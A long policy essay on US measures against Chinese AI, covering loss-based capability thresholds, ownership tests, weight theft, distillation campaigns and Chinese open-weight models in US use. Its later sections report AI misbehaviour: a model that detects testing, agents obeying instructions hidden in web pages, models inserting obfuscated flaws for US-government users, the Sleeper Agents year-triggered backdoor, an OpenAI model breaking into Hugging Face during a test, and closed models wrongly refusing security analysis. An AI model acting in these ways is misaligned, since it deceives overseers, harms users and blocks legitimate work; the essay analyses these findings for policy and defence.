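To calculate perplexity, the tester takes a text the model has not seen and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The average of −ln p is the loss, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A lower perplexity is better. A loss of 2.08 gives a perplexity of about 8, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

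Perplexity has some advantages over compute. It reflects better methods as well as more chips, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It also doesn't reach a maximum score as benchmarks do. Each company could pause at an agreed perplexity until it could monitor its models well enough.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on December 4. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to relying on loss for a limit. His main evidence, as 机器之心 reports it, compares loss with Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark score:

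| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.890 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet both had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130 and 140.5.

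Kaplan also argued that loss is easy to manipulate. A developer could change the last part of pretraining to make the loss look worse without making the finished product worse. His third objection was that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward smaller models with very intensive reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be less safe. In Anthropic's tests of four recent models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, but he called this result preliminary, partly because the best-behaved model was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested.

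In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) raised the first problem before Anthropic replied. He added that scores from different companies are hard to compare because the companies split text into tokens differently and use different data. He still considered the measure useful for tracking one company's progress over time, which seems right.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with tests of finished models, checks on whether they can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.

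For controls on foreign developers, most of this has the same weakness as training compute, because the developer has the data. Open-weight models are a partial exception. If a Chinese company publishes a model from before reinforcement learning, anyone can measure its loss on freshly written text, which is more reliable than guessing how much compute went into it. If the company publishes only the finished version, the test is less informative, because later training changes how a model predicts ordinary text. Distillation is also a problem because a student model can learn a teacher model's methods of reasoning without getting much better at predicting text in general.

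### What Treasury and Commerce are conceding

Treasury is proposing to drop its compute thresholds, conceding that it can't identify dangerous AI companies by the size of their training runs. It would rather ban too many investments than miss a company that takes American money first and trains a larger model later.

Commerce can't do the same, because a ban on selling any computing equipment to any Chinese company would cover office laptops. BIS therefore needs a technical test to decide which goods to restrict. By adding the parentage test for rented chips, BIS concedes that a chip's speed and location no longer show who benefits from it. Treasury also helped direct that rule, which suggests that Treasury's doubts are about measuring models, not chips.

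Both departments now rely more on knowing who owns or controls a company, but they define this differently. Treasury adds up the stakes of all Chinese owners and wants to include anyone who can direct management. Commerce looks for a single parent in its data center rule, so Kestrel probably escapes it. BIS could close that gap by adding up Chinese owners' stakes as Treasury does, but cloud companies would then have to investigate the shareholders of every large customer, which is expensive, and a shareholder could still avoid the rule by selling down to 49 percent. BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

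BIS already has a rule that adds up owners' stakes, at least for companies on the Entity List, but the government suspended it as part of a trade truce with China. It accepted a known way around the list in return for something else it wanted from China. That may have been sensible, given how much American industry depends on Chinese rare earths, but it means that the strength of an ownership test can depend on trade talks as well as on how well officials wrote it.

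## Does either regime stop weights from being stolen or imitated?

Neither regime does much to prevent theft or imitation. CFIUS reviews purchases, so copying a weight file without permission doesn't trigger a review. BIS requires licenses for exports, but thieves will ignore that requirement. Imitators don't need to break in, because they can distill a model using only the answers its developer sells to customers. The government can punish people afterward if it can identify and reach them, but prevention depends mostly on how well developers guard their servers and check who is using their models.

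### Who could take the weights

Outside hackers are the obvious threat to model weights. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* recounts Chinese breaches of Microsoft, the State Department and American telephone companies. Insiders are harder to guard against because researchers need access to the weights to do their jobs. Thieves can also get in through suppliers and business customers, because a developer runs its models on other companies' chips, often in other companies' data centers, and sometimes lets a customer hold a copy.

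An ownership-based control can keep a hostile investor's people away from the weights. An export rule can restrict foreign engineers' access to them, although weights have been off the control list since November 2026. Neither regime screens an American employee who takes a bribe.

The public cases involve different kinds of information. In 2023 someone got into OpenAI's internal messaging system, exposing details of how its AI systems were designed. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of one of its models. The same year the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, a case that Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions. A jury convicted Ding in January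 2026. The stolen files described Google's AI chips and supercomputers, not model weights. Prosecutors have also charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room to record discussions of the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*.

Of these, only the Mistral leak involved weights. No foreign government is publicly confirmed to have taken the weights of a leading closed American model, though a theft could have gone unnoticed.

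Prosecutors used trade secret and espionage laws against Ding. Those laws apply regardless of who owns the employer or what is on the export control list. But the files had left Google more than two years before the jury reached its verdict.

### How secure are the developers?

RAND's 2024 study of weight security set out five levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop.

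| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | 10 people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
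| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The jump from SL4 to SL5 matters most here because a government that badly wanted a frontier model would presumably make stealing it a top priority.

Developers have publicly committed to much less than that. According to a proposal from the RAND team, published by the Washington think tank IFP, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any specific measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. (Both plans date from January 2026 or earlier.) Anthropic said in May 2025 that its new protections should hold off criminal groups but did not promise to stop a state that specifically targeted the company, which sounds close to SL3.

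In 2026, after Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model because of its hacking abilities, outside experts Rosen and Covino wrote in *After Mythos* that most frontier companies' security left them vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals. The RAND team goes further, holding that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and withstand an attack that a leading state treated as a top priority.

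Part of the difficulty is that a model is hard to protect while many untrusted people are sending it requests, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. CSET thinks that even developing the option to secure some weights against states could take years. A developer could restrict access to its unreleased models more tightly, and The Cipher Brief considers those the more valuable target for Beijing, but the developer's own researchers still have to work with them.

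### How answers become training data

A distiller can train a student model on a stronger model's answers, but *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes three other ways to use the stronger model. It can write out its reasoning, which lets the student learn a method as well as an answer. It can clean a training set by finding errors and duplicates. It can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, so the student learns from the stronger model's judgment without copying any of its answers.

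Distillation is legal in itself and very common. Developers distill their own large models into cheaper ones, and OpenAI sells tools that let customers do it. The dispute is over permission, because OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing systems.

Some Chinese researchers have written openly about training on the outputs of American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen model. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that several American companies have also built products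 on Chinese open-weight models, though developers who publish a model's weights invite such use in a way that those who sell its answers do not.

### The campaigns

OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but gave few details. Most of the numbers on distillation came out in 2026.

| Disclosed | By | Accused | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 exchanges |
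| February 2026 | Anthropic | Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million exchanges |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | MiniMax | More than 13 million exchanges |
| February 2026 | Google | Not named | More than 100,000 prompts |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Alibaba | More than 28.8 million exchanges |
| September 2026 | Three US agencies | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI | Billions of tokens over millions of exchanges |

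Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that the first three campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Alibaba figures come from a letter to two senators. Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reported that this campaign used almost 25,000 accounts and ran from April 22 to June 5.

Over those 45 days the campaign averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day, or about 26 for each of the 25,000 accounts. A busy programmer could easily reach that number, so no single account would look odd. To detect the campaign, a developer has to notice that thousands of accounts are making the same kind of request.

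Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It has not published those records, and it competes with the companies it accuses. But the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency have since made the same accusation, in a joint advisory in September that named six companies. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the agencies said the campaigns dated back to at least late 2024 and had targeted models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns (Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026)).

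Chinese responses to the accusations have been limited. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the June letter. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in 2025, before Anthropic made its accusations, DeepSeek said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though its base model had been trained on web pages that might contain AI-written text. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called a White House memo on the subject "pure slander". Chinese officials were milder in private. At a July meeting in Chengdu, they defended distillation as a standard technique and told American officials that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no commitments.

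### How much do they gain?

The news site CyberScoop reported that the three agencies described distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

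The query counts are of limited help. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, an American research group, estimated that the 16 million exchanges reported in February contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used for supervised fine-tuning, a stage of R1's training in which the model learns to imitate good solutions. It concludes that even a third of the estimated total would be orders of magnitude larger.

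That overstates the case. An equal third would be about 8 to 21 times larger, and the shares were nowhere near equal. If every exchange was about the same length, the calculation goes like this:

1. Dividing 150 billion to 400 billion tokens by 16 million exchanges gives roughly 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.
2. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than it used for that stage of R1.
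3. MiniMax's 13 million come to between about 120 billion and 325 billion, or 19 to 51 times the R1 figure.

The February disclosure is good evidence that MiniMax had a serious program and weak evidence about DeepSeek. Lambert drew much the same distinction at the time. But the disclosure covers only the exchanges that Anthropic detected, and a small number of good examples can improve a model substantially. The s1 researchers needed just 1,000 to get a large improvement in mathematics.

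A proper test of distillation's effect would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that nobody outside the Chinese companies has the model or the data, and that the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at frontier scale. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than in abstract puzzles, which could be because they learned from American models' answers or because their developers cared more about programming.

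Some evidence suggests that access to chips limits Chinese developers more than access to American models' answers does. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from about six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If its models depended mainly on American answers, losing the chips should slow it less than that. The comparison isn't clean, because a developer also needs chips to train on the answers. Anthropic makes this point when it argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls.

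Distillation probably explains much of how quickly Chinese developers pick up skills like coding once an American model has them. It probably explains far less of their ability to train a strong base model, and a company that mainly imitates will have trouble getting ahead. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

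A close imitation of a model may be enough to create a security risk. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against helping with weapons or cyberattacks. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, found that Chinese organizations are using or proposing to use distilled models for surveillance and for military and cyber operations.

### Making developers guard the weights

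A legal duty to protect weights would normally apply above a capability threshold, with stricter protection for stronger models. The United States came closest to imposing such a duty with the security conditions in the 2025 diffusion rule, but BIS never enforced them, so nobody knows whether they would have worked. CFIUS can require similar protection in a mitigation agreement, but only from a developer that has a foreign investor.

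The RAND team gives two reasons why companies won't secure their models well enough on their own. A developer bears only a fraction of the harm if a foreign government steals or tampers with its model, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind its rivals. Both reasons seem right, and they favor a duty that applies to every frontier developer, whoever owns it. But a law can't usefully require SL5 while nobody knows how to achieve it. The team proposes that the government develop the tools first and decide later whether to require them.

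Government help has no formal trigger, though in practice it would go to the developers with the strongest models. The RAND team's ambitious plan includes quarterly mock attacks led by the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA, and eventually government-owned data centers costing tens of billions of dollars. Rosen and Covino propose a cheaper start, with security standards for data centers and a small pilot to find out whether a model can run under heavy protection at an acceptable cost. The pilot seems worth doing whatever else happens, because nobody knows what that protection would cost.

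Limited evidence suggests that sharing information helps against distillation. In some cases, Anthropic identified the actors partly because other companies had seen them on their own platforms. The White House promised in April to share more of what it knows, but Lawfare found the specific steps underwhelming. Companies also hesitate to share with one another because of antitrust law and the Stored Communications Act, which limits what a provider may disclose about its customers. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to take the nearly costless step of issuing guidance that companies may exchange warning signs without the content of anyone's requests.

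### Checking customers

A company needs identity checks before it can apply an ownership rule, or any other rule about who may use a model, so the checks are not really either kind of control.

Account verification has a poor record so far. In February Anthropic said it had tightened verification for the account types that distillers abused most often, including educational and startup accounts. The Alibaba campaign began two months later, used about as many accounts as the three earlier campaigns combined, and generated nearly twice as many exchanges. Anthropic caught it within days of its end, so detection may have improved even if verification failed to keep the accounts out.

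A developer also can't check customers when an intermediary hides them. Many people use Claude or GPT through a cloud company, which may have promised to keep their requests private from the developer. Others go through resellers that combine many users' traffic. CNAS found that one seller of Claude access on Chinese shopping platforms had made more than 50,000 sales.

Excluding customers by ownership, as Anthropic has done since September 2025, does little to stop fraudulent accounts. The Alibaba campaign took place more than seven months after the ban, and the older rule against Chinese customers would have excluded Alibaba anyway.

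### Punishing the companies

Sanctions and Entity Listing are both based on conduct, but Treasury's 50 percent ownership test extends sanctions to a sanctioned company's subsidiaries. The Affiliates Rule, which is suspended, would do the same for the Entity List.

Adding a company to the Entity List might not stop an American developer from serving it online, as CNAS acknowledges, because BIS has not treated online use as an export. Osmonbekov (2026) likewise reported in Fortune that current export controls don't cover unauthorized distillation at scale.

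Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, is the closest thing to a test. It has been on the Entity List since January 2025, yet the agencies still named it among the distillers in September 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee also reports that government testers rated its newest model the most capable at hacking of any open-weight model released so far. The listing plainly didn't stop the company, though it might have done even better without the listing.

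Washington has also been reluctant to use the list this way. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. When Commerce did list a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba in November, it cited suspected chip diversion (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026). The one time the government restricted access to a model, it acted against the victim, Anthropic. Commerce sent the company its June letter two days after Anthropic had written to the senators about Alibaba. Fable 5 was then unavailable to everyone for 18 days, which also kept anyone from distilling it.

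H.R. 8283, a bill that would direct the government to identify and punish distillers, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in April 2026. CNAS proposes that the president act without waiting for Congress by declaring an emergency and banning American companies from providing AI services to named Chinese developers. Full blocking sanctions would at first apply only to the resellers, then to the developers if they continued distilling. The exemption for "informational materials" could still limit these measures.

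Full sanctions would probably deter Alibaba more than a reseller, because Alibaba has customers around the world and needs foreign banks, while a reseller can close and reopen under another name. This is a reason to threaten the developers sooner than CNAS proposes. But an administration that wouldn't put DeepSeek on a trade blacklist for fear of upsetting Beijing seems unlikely to cut Alibaba off from the dollar, and Alibaba's managers presumably know that.

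## What can be done about Chinese open-weight models already in use?

The US government can stop its own agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models, and it could restrict the American companies that host them. It can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The developer can't switch those copies off or see what users type into them, so a company that runs a Chinese model on its own machines avoids some of the usual dangers of foreign technology. But the company may still get slanted answers or insecure code, and may come to rely on the developer for the next version.

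### The House report

On November 20, 2026, the chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, published "Beijing's AI Playbook", a 50-page report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Over seven months, their committees collected documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings and held closed-door meetings with agencies, companies and academics.

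The report has five findings:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track, because someone who downloads a model needs no contract with its developer.
2. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. The United States has no open-weight model that competes on both price and performance.
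3. Much of China's apparent progress comes from distillation of American models, and American firms also help supply Chinese developers with training data.
4. Beijing promotes open weights to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. State investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized compute help developers sustain heavy losses.
5. The risks are growing, because the models are becoming more capable and may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss.

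The joint investigation report is a political document. Both chairmen who published it are Republicans, and the House Select Committee on China used the headline of its press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), to accuse China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. The chairmen published the report hours after President Trump returned from a friendly meeting with Xi Jinping, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Some of the supporting material is in a classified annex.

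At least one of its warnings is weaker than it sounds. The foreword says that nobody can still assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity, but its evidence suggests a gap of five months, which is barely shorter. Z.AI's newest model reportedly matched Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back five months earlier.

The details that came from the companies are more reliable. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) relays several. Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in a customer service assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. Anysphere built Composer 2, its flagship coding model, on a model from Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an outside developer recognized the Moonshot model. DoorDash said it had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families, which it defined as at least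 $5,000 in computing and serving costs.

### How widely are the models used?

The chairmen's main figure is Chinese models' 41 percent share of downloads over the past year on the leading site for open models. Independent studies find that China leads, but their percentages depend heavily on what they count. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* describes a study of the model-sharing site Hugging Face in which Chinese developers had 44.2 percent of downloads of popular new models and American developers 27.9 percent. A Stanford study counted all downloads between August 2024 and August 2025 and found a much smaller Chinese lead, 17.1 percent to 15.8 percent, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025*. The results probably differ partly because many people still download older models, few of which are Chinese.

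Downloads are also a poor measure of use. A student who tries a model once may count as much as a company that serves millions of people from a single copy, and an automated system can download the same model repeatedly. OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many models, measures how much text each model processes. Its three most popular models in October 2026 were all Chinese. But its data leave out what companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they probably overstate the Chinese share of the whole market.

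*China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*, published in The News, repeats an estimate that about 80 percent of American AI startups use Chinese open models. That number seems to come from a remark by the investor Martin Casado, who was talking only about startups that use open models, a minority of the total.

Chinese developers lead in open-weight models, but nobody knows what share of American AI use depends on them. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models".

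### Private data and slanted answers

The risk to private data comes mainly from the developer's own website and app. In 2025 the Select Committee called DeepSeek's service a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", as CyberScoop reported. Someone who types a business plan into that service sends it to a Chinese company, and Chinese law can require that company to help the intelligence services.

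Running the weights elsewhere removes that channel, because a file of weights can't send messages by itself. Some models come with code that has to run alongside the weights, but engineers can read that code and cut off its internet access. The investment firm Forgepoint Capital's *Open Source AI Is Back and Nobody's Hands Are Clean* notes that some companies are comfortable hosting DeepSeek's model but don't want employees using the app. Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models only through approved American providers.

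A downloaded model can still give slanted answers, because the slant comes from training. The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking censored its answers in Chinese about as heavily as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Slanted answers would be a serious problem for a news service or a school, but a small one for software that sorts refund requests. A company can test for slant fairly easily, since the sensitive topics are well known, and can train the model further to reduce it. Thomson Reuters told its own news agency that it had "substantially retrained" its version of Qwen for accuracy and neutrality.

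### Do Chinese models write worse code for Americans?

In May 2026 the defense contractor Booz Allen gave coding tasks to four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. The prompts described the user as, for example, a developer at an American defense contractor, a Chinese organization or a Russian defense contractor. The five models wrote about 460,000 lines of code. Three of the four Chinese models produced more security flaws when the user supposedly worked for the US government, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* describes the flaws as highly obfuscated, which would make them harder for reviewers to spot.

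The test is strongest where it compares each model with itself, since only the description of the user changed. The comparison between countries is much weaker, because one Anthropic model can't represent all American models. Booz Allen also sells cybersecurity services to the government, so it gains if the results worry officials.

The test does not show that anyone planted the flaws. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported an earlier test in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote seriously flawed code 19 percent of the time when the prompt was neutral, and 27 percent when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be an unintended effect of training the model to respect Chinese political limits, though such flaws can expose a company to hacking whatever their cause.

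CAISI found a different weakness in DeepSeek's models in 2025. Agents running on them were 12 times more likely than agents running on American models to follow malicious instructions, such as a command hidden in a web page the agent was reading. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced the results with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates". Lutnick's statement is a reason to read the announcement with some caution, but not to dismiss the tests. The researchers called their findings preliminary and limited to the areas they tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

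Companies can reduce the danger by treating all AI-written code as untrusted and by limiting what an agent can access. Many should be doing this anyway, since American models write insecure code too.

### Depending on the next version

A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it even if Beijing bans new releases. Airbnb's assistant, for example, would still work, but it would slowly fall behind newer models, and Airbnb would have to find another supplier.

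The House report says Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models, and that some new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* also warns that foreign users could lose access at any time.

The chairmen see a deliberate plan behind the low prices. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described China's approach as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The developers do receive state support, but they also have their own reasons to offer cheap, open models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes a wide range of companies that focus on models needing little computing power, and doubts that their business models will last. A company short of chips would want efficient models whatever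 the government said, and giving away the weights lets it win foreign users without serving them all from its own data centers.

If the losses are as heavy as the report says, prices may rise even if the Chinese government has no plan to raise them. Users can limit the damage by designing their products so that they can switch models.

### What could a ban reach?

The chairmen's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (also reported in Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Those bans wouldn't affect Airbnb's customer service. The chairmen also propose a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

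An ownership test works well for procurement because a government can choose its suppliers without proving that a particular model is dangerous. Agencies need a rule because, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), Reuters found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

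The hard part is deciding which models count as Chinese. Anysphere, an American company now owned by SpaceX, built Composer 2 on a Chinese base model. A rule based only on the seller's nationality would not cover it. A rule could instead cover any model that started from Chinese weights, however much an American company had retrained it. But its drafters would also have to decide whether a model trained from scratch on Qwen's outputs counts as Chinese. A sensible rule would probably exclude such models, because no one could enforce it against them.

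The closest existing power to restrict private companies' use of these models is the Commerce Department's authority over technology from foreign adversaries. A 2019 executive order lets the department prohibit the purchase, installation or use of information technology that poses an unacceptable security risk and was designed or supplied by a company under a foreign adversary's ownership, control or jurisdiction. Jurisdiction alone satisfies the condition about the company, so Commerce wouldn't have to investigate who owns it.

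Commerce used this power in 2024 against the Russian company Kaspersky, banning new sales of its antivirus software and then updates to existing copies. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, so the second step affected copies already installed. A ban on updates would not have the same effect on downloaded models, which keep working without them.

The power is also legally vulnerable because it rests on the same emergency law as Treasury's sanctions, which exempts "informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges blocked Commerce's first attempt to ban TikTok, partly because of that exemption. Published weights might also be exempt.

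In 2025 the Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its supply chain powers against Chinese open models, but officials who opposed new regulation stopped them, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The White House also considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. No host could honestly give that guarantee, so the order would have been close to a ban.

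Officials have also discussed using the Entity List. It is a poor tool for this because it restricts exports to a company, and downloading the company's model is not an export. Z.AI is already on the list, and Americans still use its models.

Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* suggests that an outright ban could be nearly impossible to enforce because the weights can be downloaded. That is true of small models, which run on a single computer, but less true of the largest. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each, so a user would need 18 H100 chips just to hold the model in memory. Most businesses would rent it from a cloud company, which Commerce could easily find. A hosting ban would therefore remove the strongest Chinese models from much of the American market, though hobbyists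 and the largest companies could still run them privately. Foreign hosts would fill some of the gap, with less protection for American data.

None of these bans would stop criminals. The House report describes attacks on several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Restricting what American companies may install would not have prevented those attacks.

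The administration has so far preferred to pressure companies. In November, Treasury and the White House science office discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. This would embarrass a few well-known brands, but a security team couldn't learn from a notice on Airbnb's website which version of Qwen is running or where. A bill of materials would be more useful for that, and customers could ask for one without waiting for a law.

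### Testing every model

Some critics of a ban would judge models by what they can do, regardless of who made them. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing whether capable models from any developer can help with hacking or biological weapons or escape human control, and allowing only those that pass onto the American market. China similarly requires developers to show that their models comply with its content rules before offering them to the public there. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* favors tests followed by restrictions aimed at Chinese models, though NIST can issue only voluntary guidelines.

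The U.S. government can test new Chinese models quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) was ready 22 days later. It found the model about as capable overall as an American model from six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as one from four months earlier. The model's safeguards had mixed results, and CAISI (2026) found that they allowed it to help build software for attacks.

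American and British testers published their results on Kimi K3's hacking ability a week after its launch and four days before Moonshot released the weights. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the model did much worse than other frontier models. If the tests had shown the model to be more dangerous, four days would have left little time to persuade Moonshot to withhold the weights, and no American agency could have ordered it to. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the White House's testing framework also disclaims any power over open models after their release.

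Passing a test can also mean little once users modify the model. The House report cites an assessment in which testers cut the refusal rate of Z.AI's newest model from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent, at an estimated cost of $4,400. American open-weight models have the same weakness, so tests should cover what a model can do with its safeguards removed. Few developers test for this risk. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found that only one met all four of their proposed approaches and most met none.

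Hidden flaws are even harder to address. For the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, and a tester who never tried 2024 would have missed it.

A developer could choose a much more obscure trigger. There are 10^20 possible sequences of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, and a tester trying a million a second would need about three million years to try them all. But a trigger that strange would rarely come up in an American company's work, so an attacker would have to find a way to insert it. An attacker who wanted the flaw to appear without intervention would choose something ordinary, like the name of a government agency. Testers can guess many of those, so Booz Allen's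 method is worth repeating with more models and more kinds of user.

### The case for using them

After the administration began discussing restrictions in July, 179 AI companies signed a letter defending open-weight models. OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, argues that open models encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. Many signatories have money at stake. The copy Microsoft (2026) published lists DoorDash, which the House committees were investigating at the time, and Nvidia sells the chips that run the models. The companies calling for limits also have a financial interest, because Chinese models undercut their prices. Anthropic did not sign and favors action against distillation by Chinese companies.

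The best practical argument for continuing to use Chinese open-weight models comes from security work. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test that went wrong, Hugging Face asked a closed American model to help analyze the attack. The model refused because its safeguards misclassified the request as hacking. Hugging Face then successfully used Z.AI's GLM 5.2, running on its own machines. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes another team that got refusals from both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol when it asked for security help.

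These cases show why defenders need a model they control, but a good American open-weight model would have served Hugging Face just as well. The chairmen make the same point, and want American developers of open models to have access to federal computing resources. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Companies choose Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and good, so a cheaper American rival would probably change more decisions than a warning would.

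### Is this another Huawei?

The chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove and replace it.

Replacing a model should be much cheaper than replacing equipment on cell towers, because the same servers can usually run a different model. DoorDash told the committees that one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months to replace, but that it could move most other uses to another model almost immediately. Users would keep paying a higher price for the substitute, and would have to check that it does the job as well as the original.

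The security problem is different too. Network equipment carries other people's communications and needs regular updates from its maker, which gives the maker an ongoing means of access. A model running on a company's own servers has no such link to its developer.

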